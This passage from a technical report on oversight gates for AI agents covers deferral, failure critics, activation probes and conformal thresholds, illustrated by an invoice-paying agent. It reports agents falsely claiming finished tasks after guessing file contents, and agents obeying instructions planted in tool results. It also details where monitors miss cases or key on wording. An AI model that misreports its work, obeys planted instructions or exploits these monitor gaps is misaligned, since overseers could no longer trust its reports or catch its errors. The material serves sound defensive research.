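| Farzaneh and Simeone, Python | 35% of problems | 71.9% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
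| Shaikh, Python | 37% of problems | 62.3% | 74.7% | 80.9% |

In these tests, the fallback was always a stronger model, and a mistake had no consequence beyond a failed task. The tests support deferral as a way to get better results for less money. They provide less evidence about whether it prevents rare but serious mistakes, for which the success rate is the wrong measure.

### When should the check happen?

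Farzaneh and Simeone looked at just the arithmetic problems that the small model got wrong after reasoning in full. At the point where the probe would have ended the reasoning, the answer's average perplexity was still above the threshold, so the system would have deferred. As the model kept reasoning, it became more confident without correcting the mistake. The perplexity dropped below the threshold, and the system would have accepted the wrong answer.

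The deferral rates fit this account. With the same threshold, the system deferred 19.0% of problems when the software cut the reasoning off at 48 tokens, 15.9% at 80 tokens and 14.4% at 112. But accuracy was highest at 80 tokens, at 93.3%, compared with 91.3% at both 48 and 112.

The finding comes from one 7-billion-parameter model doing arithmetic, and the perplexity curve covers only wrong answers. Perplexity may well fall by a similar amount when the model is right. If so, a late score would rank answers just as well as an early one, and a lower threshold would catch the same mistakes. The result still shows that a threshold chosen for one point in the reasoning can fail at another.

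Shaikh found that the running estimate became more informative as the answer progressed, with its AUROC rising from 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end. The entropy of individual tokens was less dependable. Between about 25% and 55% of the way through, the entropy difference between right and wrong answers disappeared and briefly reversed, but the running averages kept the evidence from earlier tokens. Shaikh's small model wrote its program directly, while Farzaneh and Simeone's reasoned at length first, which may explain some of the difference in results.

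An agent can do better by waiting for more evidence before deciding whether to hand over a task. Shaikh compared two decision rules in a simulation. Under the first, the agent compared the loss from handing over with the loss from finishing the task, as if no more evidence would arrive, and it handed over 62% of tasks at the first token. Under the second, the agent allowed for evidence still to come. It handed over only 40% of tasks in total, yet it was more accurate (96.0% against 93.4%) and used less computation.

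The timing of a handover within a run also matters. In the ALFWorld runs, *ReDAct* made most of its handovers late, because the small model's uncertainty grew as a failing run went on. A late handover may still rescue a household task, but it can't recover a payment that the agent has already sent.

Stated confidence moved in the opposite direction when Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the task. The study didn't include deferral. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates were 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. The step number alone predicted success much better, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for the estimates. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, so the runs it was more confident about were more likely to fail. On questions that require searching, Gemini 3.1 Pro's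 estimates ranked runs more accurately than the step number did, although they were too high throughout.

Lin and colleagues could also locate the first wrong step in each ALFWorld run, because a built-in planner calculates the distance to the goal. Qwen3.5-9B's first step away from the goal came, on average, about a third of the way through the run. The model's stated confidence in that step averaged 86%. Only 10% of the runs with such a step succeeded. Harder tasks probably cause both early mistakes and failure, so the wrong step may not have caused those runs to fail. Still, a gate that relied on stated confidence would have let most of those steps through.

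A familiarity signal may avoid part of the timing problem. Later reasoning can't change the activations at "Castings" in the forwarded invoice, although it might change those at the same name in the payment call. A developer could record the signal from the invoice and keep it until the agent proposes the transfer. None of these experiments compared the signals from the two places.

### Predicting failure without preventing it

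An accurate failure predictor can still make an agent perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the run will fail. The small agent in the previous section that did best without interruptions comes from this study. On tasks left out of its training, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. When it put the probability of failure above 0.6, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

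The table gives success rates for three agents, with the best of the four versions of the intervention in each case.

| Agent | Task | No intervention | Best intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | Questions needing several sources | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | Questions needing several sources | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | Questions needing several sources | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | General assistant tasks | 46.7% | 16.7% |
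| Qwen3 8B | ALFWorld household tasks | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple formula. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The intervention helps only if p, the agent's failure rate without it, is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failures it fixes and d is the share of successes it breaks. In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for the intervention to help. It failed 89% of the time, for which the formula gives a gain of about 4.7 percentage points in success rate. With the same r and d, the success rate of an agent that failed on half its tasks would drop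 by 22 points.

These rates are rough because the agent completed only about five of the 50 tasks in each run, so the estimate of d is based on very few successes. The researchers also compared separate runs of the same task, and some tasks would have switched between failure and success without any intervention.

Nearly all the damage on the question tasks came from interruptions at the first or second step, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded straight away. If the agent has found the right answer but the critic wrongly predicts failure, the software undoes the answer, and the agent abandons it for an unnecessary search. The search sets off more alarms, and the agent often never returns to its original answer. Lin and colleagues describe a related behavior in chat assistants, which sometimes withdraw correct answers when a user expresses doubt.

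The critic's accuracy made little difference here. Qwen3 8B succeeded on 51% of the questions when the critic decided when to interrupt it, and on 49% when the same number of interruptions came at random. With interruptions allowed only after the fifth step, it succeeded on 53%, compared with 57% without any. Replacing the standard warning with a specific explanation raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

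Even if the software had predicted failures perfectly and interrupted only those runs, success on the questions would have risen by only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have added 7 to 11. The accounts agent could draft a transfer twice and compare the drafts, but it couldn't run the whole task twice because that would pay the invoice twice.

A gate on payments differs from these interventions because a ledger or a clerk may supply the missing fact, whereas Vasudev and colleagues handed the task back to the same agent without any new information. But the disruption could still occur. If the payment tool returns an error while the clerk decides, the agent may treat the error as an obstacle and look for another way to pay. It would be safer for the software to hold the call and return the usual confirmation once the clerk has approved the payment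 and the bank has accepted it.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention. A trial that size can show whether a gate disrupts ordinary work, but it is far too small to show whether the gate stops fraud that occurs once in a thousand payments.

### Correcting an agent from its activations

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (October 2026) came closer to testing the whole chain, because they used an activation score to trigger the intervention and measured the result. They targeted false completion reports. For example, an agent might fail to open a required file, guess its contents, and then tell the user that it has finished the task.

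The probe combines activations from the first step, the two or three most recent steps and the current step. The researchers trained and tested it on 3,210 runs by three open models with 8 to 14 billion weights. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best language-model judge on each model. Runs that ended in false reports already scored higher during the task, before the agent wrote its report.

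When the score passes 0.5, the software prompts the agent to check whether its evidence supports its progress so far, whether any tool failed, and whether it has used a substitute source. A second check covers the final report. The table gives the share of runs with a false report.

| Agent and instructions | Without correction | With correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B, told not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
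| Gemma 3 12B, told to report limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, told not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, told to report limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% |

Telling the agent to be open about its limitations removed a large part of the problem without a probe. The correction then removed more than half of what was left. However, Xu and colleagues compared the correction only with different instructions, not with the same checks at random moments or at every step, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the activation score and how much from asking the agent to check its work. They also left incomplete runs out of these rates, so we can't tell from the table whether the checks disrupted some tasks.

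This correction probably worked better than Vasudev and colleagues' warnings because it was easier for agents to follow. An agent can always admit that it couldn't open a file, but a warning doesn't help it open the file. A payment gate could similarly accept "I could not confirm this supplier" as a result, so that the agent can finish its task without sending the money.

### Choosing a fallback

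The accounts software has at least six options when the gate holds a payment.

| Fallback | When it helps | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look it up | A record outside the model contains the missing fact | The record is out of date, or the agent wrote it |
| Ask the user | The instruction has several possible meanings | The user doesn't know the answer |
| Call a stronger model | The task needs skill or general knowledge | Both models lack the same information |
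| Do a dry run | Software can show the effects without causing them | The trial differs from the real action |
| Require approval | A person has more information or authority | The person approves without checking |
| Stop | No other option is likely to help | The unfinished task causes its own losses |

Looking up an unknown supplier is a natural choice, provided the record is independent of the agent. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent's memory can turn a doubtful guess into an apparent fact unless the software stores the doubt with it. If the accounts agent had copied Brennick's account number from a forged email into the ledger, a later ledger check would wrongly confirm the forged number. This is one reason for the gate to cover changes to suppliers' bank details as well as payments.

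Questions to the user work best when the user's intention is what's missing. Lin and colleagues describe a method that picks the question expected to remove the most uncertainty about that intention:

value of question q = H(θ | h) − average H(θ | h, q, answer)

Here θ is what the user wants, h is the history so far, and H is entropy. If the manager is equally likely to mean either of Brennick's two March invoices, the uncertainty is one bit. Asking for the invoice number removes all of it, while asking whether the supplier is Brennick removes none. The software should ask only if the value of the best question outweighs the disruption to the manager. It shouldn't leave the decision to ask entirely to the agent, because in one set of tests that Lin and colleagues describe, robotic agents often went ahead despite clear uncertainty about what they were seeing.

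A stronger model is the fallback with the most evidence, but it fails on some of the same problems as the smaller one. In Shaikh's test, the small model failed on 97 problems and the larger one also failed on 43 of them, so even perfect deferral could have solved only 83.3% of all the problems. On Farzaneh and Simeone's arithmetic problems, the small model got 201 wrong, and the larger model also got 54 of those wrong. The larger model also failed on 73 problems that the small one had solved, so handing over only the right cases would have been more accurate than handing over everything.

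The overlap could be much greater for private facts. A larger model has no more information about Brennick's bank details than a small one. If both models accept the forged invoice, their agreement adds little. Lin and colleagues point out that perfectly correlated votes among agents count as one vote, however many there are. The stronger model helps only if it reads the invoice more carefully or checks the ledger.

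Dry runs suit programming best, since an agent can run its code against tests before anyone uses it. In Vasudev and colleagues' experiments, the software could also undo an action, but a bank may not be able to reverse a transfer. A dry run might still catch a malformed account number or an amount over the limit. It wouldn't catch a valid account that belongs to a fraudster unless the bank also returned the account holder's name.

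Stopping is sensible when nobody available can improve the outcome, as in about half of the high-risk situations that Zhang, Wan and colleagues replayed in ALFWorld. Stopping does little harm if the agent has only drafted a payment. If the agent has already changed the ledger, the software should reverse the change or tell the clerk.

### Does the person approving actually check?

Requiring approval protects the firm only to the extent that someone examines the request. None of the deferral experiments included a human approver, so they didn't measure how often people would approve an agent's request without reading it.

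The flagged £50,000 payment from the previous section had a 0.44% chance of being bad, so paying it without review has an expected loss of £220. A clerk who examines every request and catches nine in ten bad payments saves about £198, at a cost of £20. If the clerk examines only one request in ten and approves the rest unread, the saving falls to about £20, so the review no longer pays for itself if the delay costs the same. The approval log would look the same in both cases. Clerks may also read less carefully if most alarms turn out to be false.

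A firm could measure this by adding a few test requests with wrong account numbers, blocked from reaching the bank, and counting how many the clerk approves. It could also make checking easier by showing the account number on the invoice beside the one in the ledger. A clerk who sees only "Approve payment to Brennick Castings?" is likely to approve it quickly. For a first payment, the software could require the clerk to enter the account number from an independent source, which makes it harder to approve the payment without checking.

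Some gates, such as Anthropic's classifier for escape attempts described earlier, block an action whether or not anyone reads the alert. Automatic blocking suits actions that are almost never legitimate. Most payments to unfamiliar suppliers are legitimate, so the accounts department would still need someone to examine the ones it can't verify from the ledger.

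## How is a score turned into an alarm with a tolerable error rate?

A firm has to decide how many false alarms its clerks can handle and find a threshold that stays within that limit. It can't tell from the AUROC alone whether a useful threshold exists. Suppose two scores each rank 10 faulty payments and 100 good ones. The first ranks nine faulty payments above every good one and the tenth below them all. The second puts ten good payments at the top, then all the faulty ones, then the other 90 good ones. Both scores have an AUROC of 0.9. If the firm can accept five false alarms, the first score catches nine faulty payments and the second catches none.

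### An audit of four monitors

Gao tested monitors like those compared earlier as alarms. For each of four tasks, Gao used harmless cases held out from the training data to set two thresholds, one meant to keep false alarms below 5% and the other below 10%, and then applied both to new cases. The table gives results for the monitors that use both text and activations.

| What the monitor predicts | Harmless cases used to set the threshold | Detected, 5% limit | Actual false alarms, 5% limit | Detected, 10% limit | Actual false alarms, 10% limit |
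| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 372 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Whether a browser agent will fail | 23 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The first two monitors had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, yet at the 5% false alarm limit they missed 36% and 28% of the cases they were meant to catch. Gao had required 80% detection at both limits, and neither monitor reached it at either limit. Some of the misses happened because the thresholds were cautious, with actual false alarm rates well under 5%. But when Gao used a less cautious threshold for an activation monitor that predicts refusals, detection rose only from 71.9% to 74.7%. Most of the remaining misses happen because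 cases that should trigger an alarm and cases that shouldn't have overlapping scores.

The third task comes from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which an attacker hides an instruction in the result of a tool call. The monitor reads the agent's activations just after the agent has received that result. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt set off the monitor, and a detection if any unsafe attempt did. One monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92. At its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, and at its 10% threshold it caught four. (The AUROC describes single attempts and the detection rates describe sets of ten, so the two aren't directly comparable.)

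The main AgentDojo monitors, which read only the last token, instead raised too many false alarms. Their thresholds were meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate, but the rate was 18.7% with activations alone and 20.0% with text added. The activation monitor raised 14 false alarms in 75 cases. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more would have been about 0.2%. The test used different user tasks, which apparently invalidated the threshold. The detection rates are rough because the test had fewer than the 40 unsafe cases Gao had planned as a minimum.

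False alarms can also fall mostly on one group. On AgentDojo, a monitor that read only text had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the chat service Slack. Suppose 10% of a firm's payments go to first-time suppliers, and all of its false alarms are on those payments. If the overall false alarm rate is 5%, the gate wrongly holds about half of the payments to first-time suppliers.

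A developer can train a monitor for low false alarm rates instead of a high AUROC. When Gao tried this for refusals, the AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at a 10% false alarm limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and there were fewer false alarms. A version for the 5% limit failed because detection fell from 71.9% to 57.4%.

These monitors predicted stakes, refusals, unsafe behaviour and task failure, so their detection rates don't apply to a familiarity gate. The gate's detection rate could be even lower. If known and unknown names had normally distributed scores with equal spread, the 0.874 AUROC of Gemma's known-name latent would mean catching only about half of the unknown names at a 5% false alarm rate. A latent that is often exactly zero fits that assumption badly, so someone would have to measure the real figure. The arithmetic of false alarms and calibration still applies,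 because it is the same whatever the score measures.

### False alarms add up over a task

An agent may pass through the gate many times in one task. If each check of a harmless task has a probability p of a false alarm, it stays silent with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, all n stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Independent checks per task | Harmless tasks interrupted when p = 5% |
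| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Checks within a task are rarely independent. A gate that scores the name Brennick Castings ten times may raise ten alarms or none. Lin and colleagues found that an agent's errors at different steps are correlated, and the gate's false alarms may be too. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and we don't assume independence, we know only that the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is between 5% and 50%.

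A developer can avoid the problem by calibrating on whole tasks. For each harmless task in the record, the software keeps the highest score from any check, and the developer chooses a threshold that few of these highest scores exceed. With ten independent checks and a 5% limit per task, this works out to a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per check.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrated a single threshold in this way to catch wrong solutions to mathematics problems while a model was writing them. The false alarm rates mostly stayed within their limits, but how many mistakes the monitor caught depended on the signal. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, it caught over 90% of Mistral 7B's wrong solutions using scores from a separate model trained to check each step, and about half using Mistral's own token probabilities.

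Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, combine the scores from all of an agent's steps instead of taking the highest:

run score = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_T)

Ten steps with a score of 0.05 each give a run score of 0.40, so several mildly suspicious steps can trigger an alarm together. The steps can depend on each other in any way, because the threshold comes from the scores of complete runs. But a payment gate has to act before the run ends, so its developer would need to calculate the score at the moment of payment, both when calibrating the threshold and when using it.

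Another option is to give each task a risk budget and require checks once the agent has used it up. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation of agents that make 20 tool calls per task. With the same amount of computing, the budget raised the share of tasks with a seriously harmful action from 7.0% to 11.8%. Once the budget ran out, the checks went to low-risk actions late in the task.

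### How many harmless cases does a threshold need?

A developer needs enough harmless cases to be confident that the false alarm rate is below a limit α. The safest threshold they can set from these cases is the highest score among them, so that only scores above it raise an alarm.

Let t be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The developer's threshold is too low only if every one of the m calibration cases scored below t. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so for independent cases the chance of this is (1 − α)ᵐ. If the developer accepts a probability δ of ending up with a threshold that is too low, then:

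(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, so m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The table gives the minimum for 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

| Limit on false alarms | Independent harmless cases needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Gao had only 23 harmless cases for the browser agent, too few to set a finite threshold even at the 10% limit. The rule therefore made the threshold infinite, and the false alarm rate was zero only because the alarm could never sound.

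With the minimum number of harmless cases, the threshold is so high that the alarm may miss most real problems. More cases allow a lower threshold. With 372 harmless cases for the refusal monitor, Gao could use the 12th-highest score for the 5% limit instead of the highest. The cases also have to be independent. Ten attempts at one task count as one case, and twelve monthly payments to the same foundry probably count as little more than one.

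An accounts department has plenty of harmless payments but far fewer of the faulty ones it needs to measure detection. By the same formula, the firm needs 59 faulty payments, all caught by the gate, to show with 95% confidence that the gate misses at most 5% of faulty payments. If one payment in a thousand is faulty, the firm's record of three thousand payments contains about three. The firm could add invented frauds, but the result would then depend on how closely they resemble real ones.

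### How many of the alarms are real?

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 consequential actions, 20 of them faulty, and a monitor detects 64% of the faulty ones with a 5% false alarm rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty (20) | about 13 | about 7 |
| Harmless (980) | 49 | 931 |

Only about one alarm in five is real. If one action in a thousand were faulty, rather than 20 in a thousand, about one alarm in 79 would be real.

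The example uses the detection rate of Gao's high-stakes monitor and the limit on its false-alarm rate. The actual false-alarm rate in that test was 0.7%, which would mean six or seven false alarms, and about two of every three alarms would be real. But a developer with 69 harmless cases can't rely on that lower rate and has to plan for the clerk to handle up to 49 false alarms.

The alarm may still be acceptable if only one in five alarms is real. At £20 each, reviewing the 62 alarms costs about £1,240. If the clerk recognises nine in ten of the faulty payments, the review prevents between 11 and 12 of them, so it pays for itself when a faulty payment costs more than about £107 on average. The review is clearly worthwhile for £50,000 transfers, provided the clerk keeps checking each alarm carefully even though most are false.

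### Limiting the harm that gets through

A limit on false alarms protects the clerk's time. To protect the money, a firm can instead limit how often the agent carries out a faulty payment. Conformal risk control, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, chooses a threshold for this from past cases. For a gate that lets an action through when its score is at or below τ, the rule is to use the largest τ that satisfies:

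(H(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of past actions with known outcomes, and H(τ) is how many of the faulty ones scored at or below τ. Suppose a firm has 999 past payments, 20 of them faulty, and sets α to 1%. At most nine of the faulty payments can score at or below the threshold, since (9 + 1) / 1,000 is 1%. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next payment is faulty and gets through too.

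The method assumes that the past payments and the next one are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The next payment is then equally likely to be any of the 1,000. At most ten of those can be both faulty and let through, so the next payment has at most a 1% chance of being one of them. This limit applies even if the score is useless, but the gate would then have to hold many more payments.

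The method also requires that deferring more never increases the loss. This is true if the loss counts only faulty payments that go through, but may not be if it includes failed tasks. Interruptions can make an agent fail at something it would have done correctly, as happened with the question-answering agents described earlier. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when this requirement isn't met, the method can exceed its limit by almost any amount.

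The limit is a share of all proposed payments, not of the payments the gate lets through. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) makes this point about a system that writes control programs for machines, where the guarantee covers the probability that the system both acts and fails. If the gate lets only 100 of 1,000 payments through and nine of those are faulty, those nine are 0.9% of proposals but 9% of completed payments. A limit above the natural error rate has no effect, since a gate that holds nothing already satisfies α = 1% when one payment in a thousand is faulty. Cutting faulty payments to one in ten thousand would take at least 9,999 past payments with known outcomes, because even with that many, the extra 1 in the formula uses up the whole allowance.

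The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the firm might have collected, so a firm with an unlucky set may exceed the limit. Schirmer and colleagues compare this kind of threshold with a stricter one that stays within the limit for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. The stricter threshold has a lower detection rate.

Some methods limit the error rate among the cases a system accepts, which is closer to what a firm wants. If no threshold passes the test, the system in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) rejects every case, and the one in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) always takes the fallback action. So when data run short, these methods hold every case, whereas a limit on false alarms produces a monitor that never raises an alarm, as happened with Gao's browser monitor. For bank transfers,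 holding every case is the safer failure, and someone will certainly notice it.

### Execute-or-abstain gates for agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. A fine-tuned model reads the screen, the user's goal and the proposed tap or swipe, and a small classifier computes a risk score from that model's last hidden state. The system executes actions that score below the calibrated threshold. For the rest, another model recommends asking the user, reconsidering or stopping. The table compares CORA with the phone agent AutoGLM running alone.

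| Measure | AutoGLM alone | CORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky tasks handled correctly | 44.4% | 79.8% |
| Harm rate on risky tasks | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Unnecessary interventions on risky tasks | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| False alarms on a second benchmark, MobileRisk | 26.5% | 53.9% |

CORA was much better at choosing when to intervene, but the harm rate did not fall (the macro-averaged rate did, from 6.4% to 5.3%). CORA intervened unnecessarily 53.9% of the time on MobileRisk but only 0.4% of the time on 150 harmless tasks written in the same way as the risky ones, so a false alarm rate applies only to the set of cases it was measured on.

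The paper describes α = 0.01 as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. Its formula gives a weaker guarantee, because it counts held actions as harmless and divides by all proposed actions rather than only the autonomous ones. The risky tasks were also written separately from the calibration data to avoid overlap, which makes the test more realistic but means the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to those tasks.

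Zhang, Shen and colleagues tried to limit the average loss among the actions their simulated agents executed without a check. They took one random action from each of 40,000 runs, because actions in the same run are not independent. A threshold passed if:

observed loss + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n) ≤ limit

K is the number of thresholds they tried, and n is the number of calibration actions the gate would execute without a check. The square root is a margin for sampling error, which was about 0.010 here. The true average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.005, yet the method could not certify any limit below 0.014. With 160,000 runs, it could certify a limit of 0.009, and sometimes 0.008.

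Halving the margin takes four times as much data, so reducing it to 0.001 would take about 2.6 million actions. Much of that data is needed only because the formula doesn't account for how rare the losses are. By the earlier calculation, 2,995 executed payments with no faulty ones are enough to support a limit of 0.1%, if the developer chose the threshold beforehand.

### Guarantees for cases unlike the record

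A novelty gate is meant to catch situations missing from the record, but calibration on the record guarantees least in those situations. If the accounts agent has only paid domestic suppliers, no threshold calibrated on those payments can limit its error rate on the first overseas invoice.

One half of the problem has a solution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare a new case with n ordinary ones that played no part in training the score:

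p-value = (1 + number of ordinary cases that look at least as strange) / (n + 1)

If nine of 999 past payments look at least as strange as the new one, its p-value is 1%. A gate that holds every payment with a p-value of 1% or less will hold at most 1% of ordinary payments on average. This limit requires only that ordinary payments resemble the past ones. Novel payments can be anything, but the gate isn't guaranteed to detect them.

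Bates and colleagues prove that a standard procedure applied to these p-values limits the share of alarms that are false. The software sorts N payments by p-value, from smallest to largest, and flags the first k, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most kq/N. With 1,000 payments and q = 20%, at most one alarm in five is false on average. For a payment to be flagged on its own, it would need a p-value of 0.0002 or less, which is possible only with at least 4,999 ordinary payments for comparison. A "true" alarm here means only that the payment is unlike the record, so it may still be legitimate.

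A developer can also try to correct for the difference between the record and current use. Angelopoulos and colleagues give each past case a weight wᵢ, according to how much more common that kind of case is now than in the record. With w as the weight of the new case and Lᵢ as the loss on past case i, the threshold has to satisfy:

(Σ wᵢLᵢ + w) / (Σ wᵢ + w) ≤ α

As a kind of case becomes rarer in the record, its w grows and the left side approaches 1 at every threshold. Once no threshold meets the limit, the gate holds back the action. With perfect weights, the correction alone would therefore act as a novelty gate.

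Developers have to estimate the weights, and this can remove the protection. CORA caps its weights to keep them stable. If the cap were 10 and the record held 1,000 cases with a weight of 1, a new app would add only about one percentage point to the left side, so the gate would treat it almost like a familiar one. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, estimated weights from the activations of four safety classifiers. For three of them, the estimator separated old cases from new ones perfectly, which drove every weight to its minimum, so the correction had no effect and there was no warning that it had failed. Compressing the activations to 32 numbers helped on the one kind of change Leong retested.

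Opoku and Banahene suggest checking how many past runs the weights really rely on:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If 10 of 1,000 past runs resemble the current one and share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 10. A 5% limit needs 59 cases, so an effective sample size this low is itself a good reason to defer.

Without any correction, even small differences between the distributions of the past cases and the new one can make the guarantee useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most α plus the sum, over all past cases, of the difference between that case's distribution and the new case's. With 1,000 past cases and a difference of 0.001 for each, the sum is 1, so the bound allows any loss, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

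Conditions can differ between calibration and use even when the request is the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers a model calibrated while it answers alone and then used where it can read other agents' answers. The model may now adopt the other agents' mistakes, so the error rates measured during calibration no longer apply.

Watching for a change in the overall pattern of scores is too slow to catch a single bad payment. Leong's detector needed about 40 cases on average to detect a change. Its false alarm rate also rose 5.4-fold on ordinary mixed traffic, unless Leong recalibrated it on that traffic.

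A firm could combine two thresholds. A novelty check, calibrated on ordinary payments, would send anything strange to the clerk. A second threshold, calibrated only on past payments that passed the novelty check, would limit the harm from the rest, with a statistical guarantee that holds for familiar payments. But if the model's activations don't encode what is new about a payment, as seems to have happened with the misplaced coin, the payment passes the novelty check and goes through under a guarantee that doesn't apply to it.

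## What makes the signal unreliable, and what would make it robust?

A threshold on a familiarity score keeps its error rate only while the score measures the same thing. That can change if the probe learned something other than familiarity, if earlier text changes the activations, if a developer updates the model, or if someone tries to get past the gate. Most of the evidence comes from probes for harmful requests or factual knowledge, because no published study seems to have followed a familiarity gate in use.

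### Probes that learn the wrong difference

A probe trained on famous and invented names may learn to detect odd spelling or length instead of familiarity. Brzezinka's obscure real names, described earlier, guard against this.

The words around a name can also distort a probe's results. Tamoyan and colleagues tried several ways of putting the same fact into a sentence, and only one wording consistently gave a signal free of such artefacts. They rejected the wording "The player Youri Djorkaeff was born in the city of", for example. Its last words depend on the kind of fact, and a model recalls some kinds of fact correctly more often than others. A probe that reads the last token might therefore score well just by detecting the kind of fact, though Tamoyan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

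Researchers have studied the same problem more closely in probes that detect harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same two collections, but no probe detected more than 44% of the requests in other harmful collections. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B was 99.5% accurate on the familiar collections but detected only 29.0% of the requests in one new collection and 41.7% in another.

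To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar collections, so high accuracy there is no evidence that a probe detects harm. Next, they made the content of each harmful request harmless but kept the phrasing, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Finally, they reworded these harmless versions. The table gives the probes' accuracy on one collection, AdvBench.

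| Model | Original requests | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes still flagged about three quarters of the harmless requests that kept the original phrasing, but few of the reworded ones. They also reacted to single words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. Reading a different layer did not solve the problem. Yet when the researchers asked the models directly whether requests were harmful, the answers were right at least 96.5% of the time. The probes had learned to detect wording, which was easier than detecting harm.

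In the accounts department, the developer could run a similar test on a familiarity probe. The score should change when the developer changes only the supplier's name on an invoice, and stay about the same when the developer keeps the name and rewrites the rest of the invoice.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, so some of the misses may come from a badly placed threshold rather than a poor ranking. They also trained each probe on only two collections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 105,000 prompts from 18 collections, training on all but one collection at a time and testing on the one left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections and 0.912 when they did not. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion weights, the difference ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. More varied training data therefore seems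 to help a lot, but testing on the same collections used for training still overstates how well the probe works on new ones.

Fomin also measured how much each SAE latent's weight in the probe depended on a single collection:

retention of latent j = min over i of (weight of j without collection i) / (weight of j with all collections)

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) measures a latent's retention, the share of its weight that remains when a collection of data is left out. If leaving out a collection of emails cuts the weight from 2.0 to 0.2, retention is at most 0.1, so the latent was probably detecting emails. Between 28% and 44% of the most important latents depended on particular collections in this way. Standard methods for making a probe ignore such differences did not close the gap in its performance on new kinds of task. These latents do not causally account for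 the gap either, so a developer shouldn't expect deleting them to close it.

As a partial remedy, David and Fomin tried adding a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and reading the activations at the end of the instruction. The instruction is then discarded so that it can't affect the model's reply. This raised the average AUROC on left-out collections by up to about 0.04, and AUROC improved in 22 of 27 combinations of model and collection. Asking for meaningless labels, A or B, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". The gain was small for Qwen3.5 9B, whose probe was already close to perfect. David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probe detects real harmfulness.

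A familiarity gate could add an instruction to classify the supplier as known or unknown. Nobody seems to have tried this. The model's answer would not need to be reliable, because the probe would read only the activations.

### What the agent has already read

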